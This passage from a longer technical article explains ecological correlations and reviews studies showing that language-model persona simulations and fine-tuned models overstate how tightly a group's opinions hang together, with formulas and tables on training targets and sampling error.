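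### Patterns that exist only between groups

Group averages can also be related in ways that individual opinions are not. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) demonstrated this with 1930 United States census data on people aged ten and over. The percentage of people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946 across nine regions, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 across individuals. Robinson called a correlation between group figures an "ecological" correlation.

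In a second comparison, the individual and regional correlations even had opposite signs. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (10% against 3%), a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, a correlation of −0.619, probably because immigrants mostly settled where other people were more literate. Someone who saw only the regional figures could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

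Robinson's equation links the two kinds of correlation. In terms of between-group shares, it becomes

$$r = \sqrt{s_x s_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-s_x)(1-s_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the between-group shares of the two answers, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among people in the same group. When the two shares are equal, this is the formula Hamaker used for repeated interviews, with groups in place of people.

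Suppose countries account for 5% of the variance in each of two values, and the country averages correlate at 0.9. If the two values correlate at −0.05 within countries, the correlation across all individuals is 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.05, which is almost zero. The two values would rise together along a nearly straight line on a chart of country averages but show no visible relationship on a chart of individuals.

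Country averages can correlate so strongly because averaging cancels most individual differences and leaves mainly the effects of things that differ between countries. Wealth and religious history, for example, may influence many values at once. Correlations can also be stronger when the groups are larger. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 when he combined them into nine regions.

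This helps explain why maps of world values look so orderly. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators, so they are a good summary of how countries differ. But a Brazilian who is more secular than other Brazilians won't necessarily share the other views common in secular countries.

Hofstede's dimensions have the same limit. They include individualism (how far people are expected to look after themselves) and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Hofstede built them from correlations between nations and warned against applying them to individuals. When he and his colleagues compared organisations, they found six entirely different dimensions. So a developer can't assume dimensions that work well for nations will suit companies or online forums.

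Another weakness of national comparisons is that countries are not independent cases, which *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?* lists among its reasons for caution. Norway and Denmark, for instance, share so much history that finding the same pattern in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two unconnected societies.

Sometimes two traits that are strongly related among individuals are unrelated in the group's totals. Americans today tend to be either liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans. But Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, reports that from 1952 to 2011 the Democratic share of partisans was virtually unrelated over time to how liberal the public's policy preferences were. The party in power gains supporters when things go well, but demand for its policies falls as it carries them out, so the public often becomes more conservative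 under a Democratic president and more liberal under a Republican one. A developer who saw a community become more Democratic couldn't assume that it had also become more liberal.

Even national averages from large samples don't always form a coherent pattern. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three four-question scales from the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire on 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. Researchers usually want a scale to have a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well its questions go together, of at least 0.7. Calculated from the country averages, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence (how freely people can enjoy themselves) and −0.71 for power distance. A negative figure means countries that scored high on some questions tended to score low on others.

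Hofstede's original scales had scored much higher in 1980, with 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance, but he had surveyed only IBM employees and used partly different questions. He had suggested that poorly matched samples could explain weak results like these, so Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28. No scale rose above 0.37. The new country scores also correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 with the published scores for the same dimensions. The samples averaged about 400 people per country, so random differences between individuals should have had little effect on the country averages. The more likely problem is that the four questions in each scale don't measure the same thing.

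## Do language models exaggerate how coherent groups are?

Surveying a community takes time and money, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to answer as its members would. In persona prompting, they describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old college graduate who votes Republican, and ask for that person's answers. Many such personas make up a simulated public. If the simulated people agree with each other more than real people do, or hold opinions that fit together more closely, a developer who tests a group profile on them will overestimate how well the profile describes the real group.

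### Simulated Americans

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared language models' simulated answers to three American surveys with the real answers. The researchers gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. In the first survey, 622 online workers answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, abortion and free speech. In the third, 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in five areas.

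The table divides each simulated figure by the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

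At these ratios, two unrelated issues that correlate at 0.15 among people would correlate at between 0.24 and 0.70 among personas. Simulated members of the same party also agreed with each other too much. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.20, so sampling error can't explain the gaps.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, exaggerated the most. But the researchers tested it only on the first survey, and it answered all of a persona's questions at once, so its earlier answers could have influenced its later ones.

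### Why matching the totals doesn't help

Researchers can adjust a simulated public until it gives each answer as often as real people do. On the first survey, this lowered the correlation between answers on unrelated issues only from 1.7 to 1.5 times the human level for Qwen, and from 2.8 to 2.4 times for Gemma. Matching answer frequencies within each party removed the exaggerated gap between the parties, but Gemma's correlations were still twice as high as people's.

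A simulation can match how many people support each policy without matching how many support both. Suppose 80 of a party's 100 members support each of two policies. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 64 members support both, 32 support only one, and four support neither. But a simulation could have the same 20 personas reject both policies, so that 80 support both and nobody supports only one. The totals would still be correct, but the two opinions would be perfectly correlated. The adjustment tends to preserve such correlations because it largely maintains the personas' order on each question, from most to least supportive.

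Researchers can also try to make the personas less stereotypical. They can raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. They can also tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona an invented life story. With Qwen, all three methods lowered the correlations, but mainly by adding noise.

Random noise in personas' answers weakens the correlations between issues, just as measurement error does in people's answers. Suppose people's answers on two issues correlate at 0.2, and their answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.7. The personas' answers are equally reliable, but their answers on the two issues correlate at 0.4. Adding enough randomness to halve the personas' reliability, to 0.35, also halves the correlation between issues, to 0.2. That correlation now matches the human one, but only because each persona answers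 the same question much less consistently than a person does.

The next table shows this trade-off for Qwen on the first survey. All the simulated rows match the totals within each party. The first column gives the typical error for one pair of questions, converted from the single error that Bang and colleagues report for the whole set of correlations.

| | Typical error in a correlation | Reliability (human level = 1) | Correlation between unrelated issues (human level = 1) |
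|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Basic personas | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Invented life stories | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Basic personas, made consistent | 0.27 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Invented life stories, made consistent | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| Personas with stable deviations | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Across all the usual remedies, Qwen's reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Two answers from the same persona fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for people interviewed ten days apart. A simulated panel would therefore seem to show many people changing their minds when nobody had. When the researchers shifted probability toward each persona's most likely answers to make the personas answer consistently, the excess correlations came back.

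The remedies also failed on Gemma, but in a different way. Its personas were already fairly consistent and stayed so under most of the remedies, but their opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.7 to 2.0 times as correlated as people's.

### Stable disagreements with the party

Bang and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, makes each persona disagree with its party on the same issues every time. It adds a level of political engagement (high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%) to the basic description. It also adds how important the persona finds each of six broad values, such as tradition and security, and a set of deviations from the party line. For example, a Democrat might be much more conservative than most Democrats on taxes but slightly more liberal on banks.

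The method draws all of these at random, without using any real person's answers. Highly engaged personas get no deviations, while less engaged ones get them on about four in five issues. The researchers then make the answers more consistent and adjust them to match the party totals. In effect, they take a model that relies too much on party and add the kind of stable personal deviations that Lauderdale and colleagues found in real opinions.

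The method assumes that people with little interest in politics have unusual but stable opinions, whereas Converse would have expected many of them to be guessing. None of the surveys asked about interest in politics, so Bang and colleagues checked this using strength of party loyalty instead. In the first survey, independents' answers had a test-retest correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for strong partisans. This supports the assumption, though people can be independent and still follow politics closely.

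When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human reliability, their method had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. For Qwen on the first survey, the typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the best alternative. The result was least certain for Gemma on the spending survey, where their method had the lowest error in only 76% of resamples. Most of the improvement came from the issue deviations. The value priorities reduced the error for Qwen but slightly increased it for Gemma. When the researchers replaced these additions with hobbies and daily routines, more than half of the improvement disappeared.

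The simulated correlations still differed from the human ones more than those from a second human sample would. Once the researchers matched the party totals, the method did worse with GPT-6.1-Sol than telling the model that people hold mixed views. The model applied each deviation to every question on the subject, so its answers within a subject were about twice as strongly correlated as people's answers.

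The more serious limit for developers is that stating deviations on some subjects does little to reduce over-correlation on others. When Bang and colleagues stated them for three of the five subjects, Qwen's answers on the other two were correlated at 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 before. Developers therefore have to list the issues in advance. Because the deviations are random, the method also can't identify where members of a particular community depart from their party.

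### Answers that follow the persona too closely

A longer description of each person doesn't remove the problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and described each with 31 attributes: their country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and answers to 21 questions about Schwartz's values. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 attitude questions as each of the 14,000 people. The models received each question separately, so they couldn't use earlier answers to stay consistent.

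On a scale where the total variation in people's answers to a question is 1, the 31 attributes accounted for 0.19 of the variation among people, 0.62 in Gemini's answers and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini's. The remaining variation, which includes individual differences and measurement error, was 0.81 for people, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't make up the difference, because the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation the attributes left unexplained among people.

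The models were better at giving the average answer for a profile than at matching the person it described. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, while people's own answers correlated with that average at 0.44. The models' correlation with the matched person's answer was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A simple regression on the same 31 attributes, with weights fitted to real answers, correlated with the person's answer at 0.44.

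Both models' answers depended heavily on whichever value sounded most like the question. On support for reducing income differences, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but 14% in people's answers, for which country was the best predictor. On whether children should learn obedience, the attributes produced more variation in each model's answers than the total variation in people's answers. So when a model is given a group's value profile, the opinions it produces may follow from those values much more rigidly than the members' own opinions do. The prompt always listed the values just before the question, which may have strengthened this effect.

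The models also left out nearly everyone who doesn't care about politics. About 20% of the real respondents said they were "not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of its personas. If disengaged people's opinions are the least coherent, as Converse found, leaving them out removes much of the public's incoherence.

### Five dimensions or ten?

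Suchecki and Florès also estimated how many independent patterns the 15 answers contained. They used the participation ratio, which they calculate from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix. It depends only on the number of questions $m$ and the average squared correlation between them, $\overline{r^2}$:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

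$D$ would be 15 if the 15 answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together perfectly. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The formula gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

Some of the ten human dimensions are probably noise, because random mistakes weaken correlations and so raise $D$. If people's answers had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would lower the human figure to about 7. With a reliability of 0.5, it would fall below 5. GPT-5-mini's answers also contain some noise, and correcting for it lowers the model's figure to about 4. So measurement error could explain much of the difference between people and the model, though probably not all of it.

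Noise is a much weaker explanation for the models' dependence on the persona. Suchecki and Florès calculate that human reliability on a typical question would have to be as low as 0.22 for this gap to disappear. Bang and colleagues' comparison also avoids the problem, because Qwen's correlations were too high even when its personas answered about as consistently as people.

### Is a persona better than a lookup table?

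A model that relies so much on demographics should at least know what people in each demographic group usually say. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *When Synthetic Users Fail* by comparing four models with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on others. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3.

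On American attitudes, the table correctly predicted 59% of individual answers, and the best model only matched it. On values questions from 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 28% for the models. The comparison favours the table, which used real answers to the same questions. The results show that a developer who already has survey data gains little from personas, but they leave open whether personas are useful where there is no survey.

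Chen and colleagues also found that political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the share was about 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models. The models' figures came from only about 100 people per question, and small samples inflate these shares. With seven political categories, chance would add only about 6 percentage points. It could add much more with dozens of countries, so the cross-national figures are less reliable.

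A model can exaggerate group differences this much even if it estimates each group's percentages correctly. Suppose 61% of one group and 39% of another say "yes", which makes the between-group share about 5%. If the model always gives each group's most likely answer, everyone in the first group says "yes", everyone in the second says "no", and the share rises to 100%. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bang and colleagues drew Qwen's and Gemma's answers at random according to the models' probabilities, and party still explained too much of the variation in answers.

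The models did much better when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer. Their overall American results then differed from the real ones by only 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A developer who checked only the overall results could easily miss the exaggerated differences between groups.

### Work attitudes in Lithuania

Outside politics, models still make opinions fit together too closely, but they don't always exaggerate group differences. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. A standard test found that a third of the pairs of related scales were too similar to count as separate concepts in the real answers, compared with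 two thirds in the simulated ones.

Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), extended the comparison to 47 models. The average correlation between questions was 0.36 in the median model, compared with 0.25 among the same 100 people. On a combined score for several statistical properties, the 100 people's real answers scored 0.89 and the best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies how often people give each answer and how the answers correlate, scored 0.82 when fitted to the other 163 employees' answers.

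Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured group differences by changing one fact in a profile and running the model again. Changing whether someone was a manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and others. Changing education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though only 15 people had just a secondary education. Changing gender made almost no difference, and the survey showed no reliable gender difference either.

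These results don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues', because the two studies measured different things. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured the gap between group averages, while Chen and colleagues measured the between-group share, which also rises when members of the same group become more alike. A gap of 0.46 standard deviations between two equal groups gives a share of 5%. If the gap stays the same and the spread within each group halves, the share rises to 17%. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's profiles also did not include party labels, which may invite more stereotyping than job titles.

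Newer and larger models have not reliably done better. In five of ten product lines in the Lithuanian comparison, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no newest release scored higher by that much. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the larger models exaggerated the importance of demographics at least as much as the smallest one.

### The right pattern, but too strong

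Language models are much better at identifying which opinions go together than at simulating how loosely those opinions are linked in most people. Bang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ma and Powell, which found that language models predict the average association between pairs of attitudes fairly well.

Bang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they simulated an experiment in which people read a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before answering questions on federal spending. Qwen's basic personas largely reproduced the pattern of effects across stories and questions, with a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects. But the average simulated effect of a story on answers about its own subject was 0.64 standard deviations, more than six times the human effect of 0.10. Stable deviations reduced the simulated effect only to between 0.39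 and 0.48.

A model could therefore help a developer identify which issues are likely to be related in a community, as long as the developer then uses survey data to measure how strongly they are related. Detailed information about individuals also helps. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe work by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 Americans. Simulations based on long interviews predicted people's survey answers almost as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. Simulations based only on demographics were less accurate.

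### Models trained on survey answers

So far, the evidence of exaggeration comes from general-purpose models that receive a description in a prompt. Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on real survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite studies in which fine-tuning brought the predicted share of people giving each answer closer to the real share. But as with the adjustments Bang and colleagues tried, more accurate shares don't guarantee realistic combinations of answers.

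There is less evidence on whether models reproduce how views combine, and it is mostly discouraging. According to Bang and colleagues, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated professional philosophers and found that the simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, only partly fixed this.

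Training on individual people's answers may work better than training on group totals, because it shows the model which answers came from the same person. Kim and Lee fine-tuned a model on several rounds of the General Social Survey, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that it predicted people's missing answers well. It did worse on questions that had never been in the survey, which are the ones a community profile is supposed to help with.

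## What does loose structure in opinion do to a model trained on a group's profile?

Fine-tuning on real survey answers can correct much of what a model gets wrong about a group, though how much depends on what the training rewards. Loosely connected opinions cause serious problems for some uses of the trained model and hardly any for others.

### The most common answer or the whole split?

If two groups answer a yes-or-no question 55–45 and 45–55, a distributional target preserves the 10-point difference between them, but a modal target increases it to 100 points because it keeps only each group's majority answer.

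Scoring a model by its accuracy encourages this. If 60% of a group say yes, a model that always says yes will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time will match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. In general, if a share $p$ of the group says yes and the model says yes with probability $q$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best score is always at one end, where the model gives only the majority's answer. A developer can avoid this by scoring the model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. The average score is then $p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest when $q = p$. With this score, a model can learn a group's split even if it sees only one person's answer at a time.

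Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target directly in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with the share of each of 22 groups (such as Southerners, Republicans and Hindus) that gave each answer. They trained several models on it and tested them on questions from other surveys. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted split into the real one. On a yes-or-no question, this is the error in the share saying yes. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

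| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Group named in the prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Trained on the most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Trained on the full split | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Resampled survey respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training on the most common answer produced 15% to 33% of the improvement that training on the full split of answers did. Llama-2-7B is old and small, but training on the full split also helped Llama-3-70B, reducing its error on the other Pew questions from 0.138 to 0.094.

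Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that Suh and colleagues used for comparison, shows how badly accuracy can mislead. It combines several models trained on text from different communities. It got the group's most common answer wrong 56% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary prompt, but its distance from the group's real split of answers was 0.285, much worse than giving every answer the same probability.

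Training on individual people's answers can have the same effect if the reward is wrong. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. The models received a short description of each respondent, including their religion and how traditional their values were. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, predicted 57.9% of people's answers correctly, up from 49.7% before fine-tuning. But the spread of its answers (their standard deviation) fell from 64% to 50% of the human level. Making its sampling more random barely changed this.

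The fine-tuned model's answers did move closer to the real distributions overall, because they were centred in a better place, but they lost some of the disagreement. A smaller model lost much more when Ziaei tried to reward it for matching the distribution. Its spread fell from 73% of the human level to 21%. The reward for each answer was the share of people in that country who had given it. The average of this reward is the accuracy formula above, so the model scores best by always giving the most common answer.

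Even without training, a model's agreement with individuals can also improve while its fit to the group gets worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six facts about each person. Changing the prompt's layout and style raised agreement with the real answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the average squared error also rose in eight of those 23. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, more formal prompts improved agreement about federal oversight of vaccine safety but made the overall distribution of its answers less realistic.

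A modal target exaggerates the differences between groups on each question separately, so the problem has little to do with constraint and would arise even if every member's opinions fitted together perfectly.

### What fitting each question leaves open

As the adjusted personas showed, a model can have the right split on every question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suh and colleagues trained their models to minimise this average over groups $g$ and questions $q$:

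$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\right]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model's split on a question matches the group's. Each term of the loss involves only one question, so the loss doesn't depend on which answers come from the same person. For example, any given model has the same loss on the following two towns of 100 people.

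| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Want more housing and more parking | 40 | 10 |
| Want more housing only | 10 | 40 |
| Want more parking only | 10 | 40 |
| Want neither | 40 | 10 |

In each town, 50 people want more housing and 50 want more parking. But in Town A, 80% of the people who want more housing also want more parking, compared with 20% in Town B.

Weak constraint makes this gap matter less for any two questions. If a group splits evenly on both and the answers correlate at 0.15, about the average that Baldassarri and Gelman found, 29% of people say yes to both. A model that treats the questions as unrelated would predict 25%, which is close enough for most purposes.

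Over many questions, small correlations add up. Take ten evenly split questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. About 5% of people will give at least eight liberal answers if the answers are unrelated, but about 17% will if a single left-right dimension makes every pair correlate at 0.15. A model trained one question at a time could therefore get all ten splits right and still produce less than a third of the group's consistent liberals. This matters to anyone using the model to simulate members, or to speak as one member through a long conversation, but not to someone who only wants to know how the group divides on each issue.

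In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) tested what it takes for a model to learn the combinations of answers people give. They trained models on nine of the European Social Survey's 21 questions on Schwartz's values and tested them on the other 12, which measure different values. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The first column is the average error in the predicted share of people giving each answer. The second is the error in Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly answers about the same value correlate.

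| Training | Error in answer shares | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.507 |
| One question at a time | 0.024 | 0.363 |
| Questions in a fixed order, with earlier answers shown | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Separate models for shares and combinations | 0.024 | 0.078 |

Training on one question at a time roughly reproduced the share of people giving each answer, but not the links between answers to different questions. The links were presumably too weak, because only a simulated person's background connected their answers. In prompted models, the links are too strong. Showing the model each person's earlier answers mostly fixed the links but made the shares less accurate.

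The method in the last row trains one model on single questions and another on whole questionnaires. The second model produces many complete sets of answers, and the researchers then give some sets more weight until the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction. For example, the second model might produce the pairs of answers in Town A, while the first predicts that 60% want more housing and 60% want more parking. Reweighting matches those shares by changing the 40, 10, 10 and 40 people to about 50, 10, 10 and 30. The two opinions are still about as closely linked as before.

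This worked almost as well with only 1,000 people's questionnaires, where the error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on one question at a time. That is encouraging for small communities, but a developer would need each person's full set of answers. Many published surveys provide only a table of group percentages, which doesn't show how people's answers to different questions are linked. Huang and colleagues also measured the links only between questions about the same value, so their results don't show whether the method reproduces the looser links between different subjects.

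*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares whole respondents. The researchers took 100 questions from each of two American surveys and measured how far real people were from the most similar simulated person. They focused on the people whom the simulation covered worst and divided the distance by the equivalent distance between real people, so 1 would be ideal. On the World Values Survey, six prompted models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real shares scored 1.16. Correcting the models' shares lowered their scores to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than the random draws. A Gaussian copula, which copies the correlations between answers as well as the shares, scored 1.04. The copula and the random draws had an advantage because they used answers from the same people they were tested on. Even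 so, the comparison suggests that a model with the right shares may capture only a little of how real people combine their answers.

Training a model on what a group's members write doesn't seem to teach it which of their opinions go together. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans, conservatives and older people. For eight of ten groups, its answer shares on World Values Survey questions were closer to the real ones than those of a model only prompted to imitate the group. But it was worse at reproducing the correlations between answers to different questions. The similarity between its correlations and the human ones was only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.999 for two halves of the survey sample.

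However, Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the averages of the ten groups. As with Robinson's regions, correlations between group averages can differ greatly from those among individuals. The results show that the model misrepresented how the groups differ across questions, but they don't show how well it would simulate one German's set of opinions.

### Predicting answers to new questions

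Weak constraint is a much bigger obstacle to predicting one member's answer to a question nobody has asked the group than to predicting the group's average answer.

Even a model that predicts every group's average exactly can explain only the between-group share of the variation between individuals. Using a person's opinions on other issues helps, but by Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates, any number of them would explain only about 14% to 24% of that variation. Ziaei's results fit this. After training on 100,000 answers, with a description of each person's values, the best model predicted 57.9% of answers to new questions correctly, compared with 52.6% for always choosing the most common answer to each question.

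A group's average doesn't have the same limit, because the individual differences mostly cancel. But a developer can't work out a group's average opinion just by asking what follows from its values. Suppose a group scores half a standard deviation above the national average on valuing security, and that valuing security correlates at 0.2 with wanting more police. If nothing else about the group affects its views on policing, it should be a tenth of a standard deviation above average in wanting more police. On a policing question that splits the nation evenly, about 54% of the group would favor more police. A model that assumes valuing security fully determines views on policing would predict 69%.

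The real figure could also be far from 54%, since a group's history, laws and leaders affect its average too. How groups have differed on similar questions in the past is a better guide, and a model can learn this from SubPOP. Suh and colleagues found that training improved the model's predictions on new subjects and for groups that weren't in the training data. For the 22 groups it had trained on, the model closed an average of 47% of the gap between the untrained model's error and the error from resampling the respondents, compared with about 43% for new groups. It had also learned something about the particular groups, because its predictions for people with one level of education were closest to the real answers of people with a similar level.

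The usefulness of this accuracy depends on how much groups differ. An error of 0.106 would be about 11 points on a yes-or-no question. When the between-group share is 2%, two equal groups differ by about 14 points, so an error that large could hide most of the difference between them. Accuracy also varied by subject, with an average error of 0.053 on questions about trust in science and 0.145 on questions about guns. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that training Mistral-7B on 25 times as much data would reduce its error from 0.096 to about 0.07, still more than twice the error from resampling.

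Answers to new questions may be harder to predict than answers from new groups. Huang and colleagues found that the model's error in answer shares was 0.014 for familiar questions in new countries, 0.024 for new questions in familiar countries, and 0.038 when both were new. The comparison is rough because the questions and people differed between these tests. All three errors were well below the untrained model's.

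If a community isn't in any large survey, a developer can ask its members a few questions and estimate their answers to the rest. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Group Preference Optimization*. They trained a small additional model on the answers of some groups, then gave it a new group's answers to a few questions (15 or 20 in the main tests) and used it to predict how that group's answers would split on others. Its predictions scored 7.1% better than the next-best method's for American groups and 8.4% better for countries.

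Zhao and colleagues' model assumes that, given the examples, a group's answers to the remaining questions are independent of each other. They tried dropping this assumption and saw no noticeable improvement. That is unsurprising, since a group's percentages contain no information about which answers came from the same person. They also tested the method on individuals, using 12 of a person's answers to predict 18 others, and it did better than the alternatives. But all 30 questions came from one survey on one topic, such as guns. Predicting a person's views on guns from their views on something else would be a harder test.

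Models can also go wrong by inferring too much from a person's values. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. It estimated that 61% of Americans in a 2017 survey would say men and women are similar in their workplace abilities, and the real figure was 63%. For men who described themselves as having traditional values, Jev's estimate fell to 16%, but the real figure was 56%. For women with traditional values, it estimated 20%, and the real figure was 62%.

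So Jev was nearly right about the whole population but very wrong about the people whose values it had been given. It was less accurate about the whole population on whether men and women are similar as parents, missing the share who thought so by 23.5 points. Still, its error about the people whose values it had been given is what one would expect from a model that treats a group's values as if they settled the group's opinions on new issues. Lin and Wei found that community training helps to simulate individuals, but a model can improve on a demographic prompt and still link values to opinions too tightly.

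### Noise or a change of mind?

Groups do change, and a developer has to decide whether a new survey shows a real change or just a different sample. If the two surveys are independent and have $n_1$ and $n_2$ respondents, the expected squared change in the share saying yes is

$$E\left[(\hat p_2 - \hat p_1)^2\right] = (p_2 - p_1)^2 + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share in the survey and $p$ is the true share. The last two terms are the sampling error, including any randomness in how individual members answer. With 500 people in each survey and opinion near 50%, they amount to a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The share on a single question would therefore have to move by about six points before the developer could be confident that opinion had changed. In a community where only 50 people answer each survey, it would have to move by about 20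 points.

With many questions, the developer can estimate the typical real change by subtracting out sampling error. If the typical (root-mean-square) observed change is 4 points and sampling error accounts for 3.2, the typical real change is about 2.4 points ($\sqrt{4^2 - 3.2^2}$). This shows whether retraining on the new survey would mostly teach the model noise, though it doesn't identify which questions opinion changed on.

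A modal target (the group's most common answer) is much more vulnerable to sampling error than a distributional target (the share giving each answer). If 51% of a group's members give one answer and opinion doesn't change, two surveys of 500 people each will find different majority answers about 44% of the time. If 55% do, this will happen only about 2% of the time. In either case, a distributional target would typically differ by about three points between the surveys.

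Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used resampling to separate real movement from noise. They followed 40 countries across three or four rounds of the World Values Survey and plotted each country's path on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They redrew the respondents at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the path each time. They divided the distance between each path's start and end by its total length, which gives 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a path that ends near where it began. They labelled a country's path only if the whole range of resampled results supported the label.

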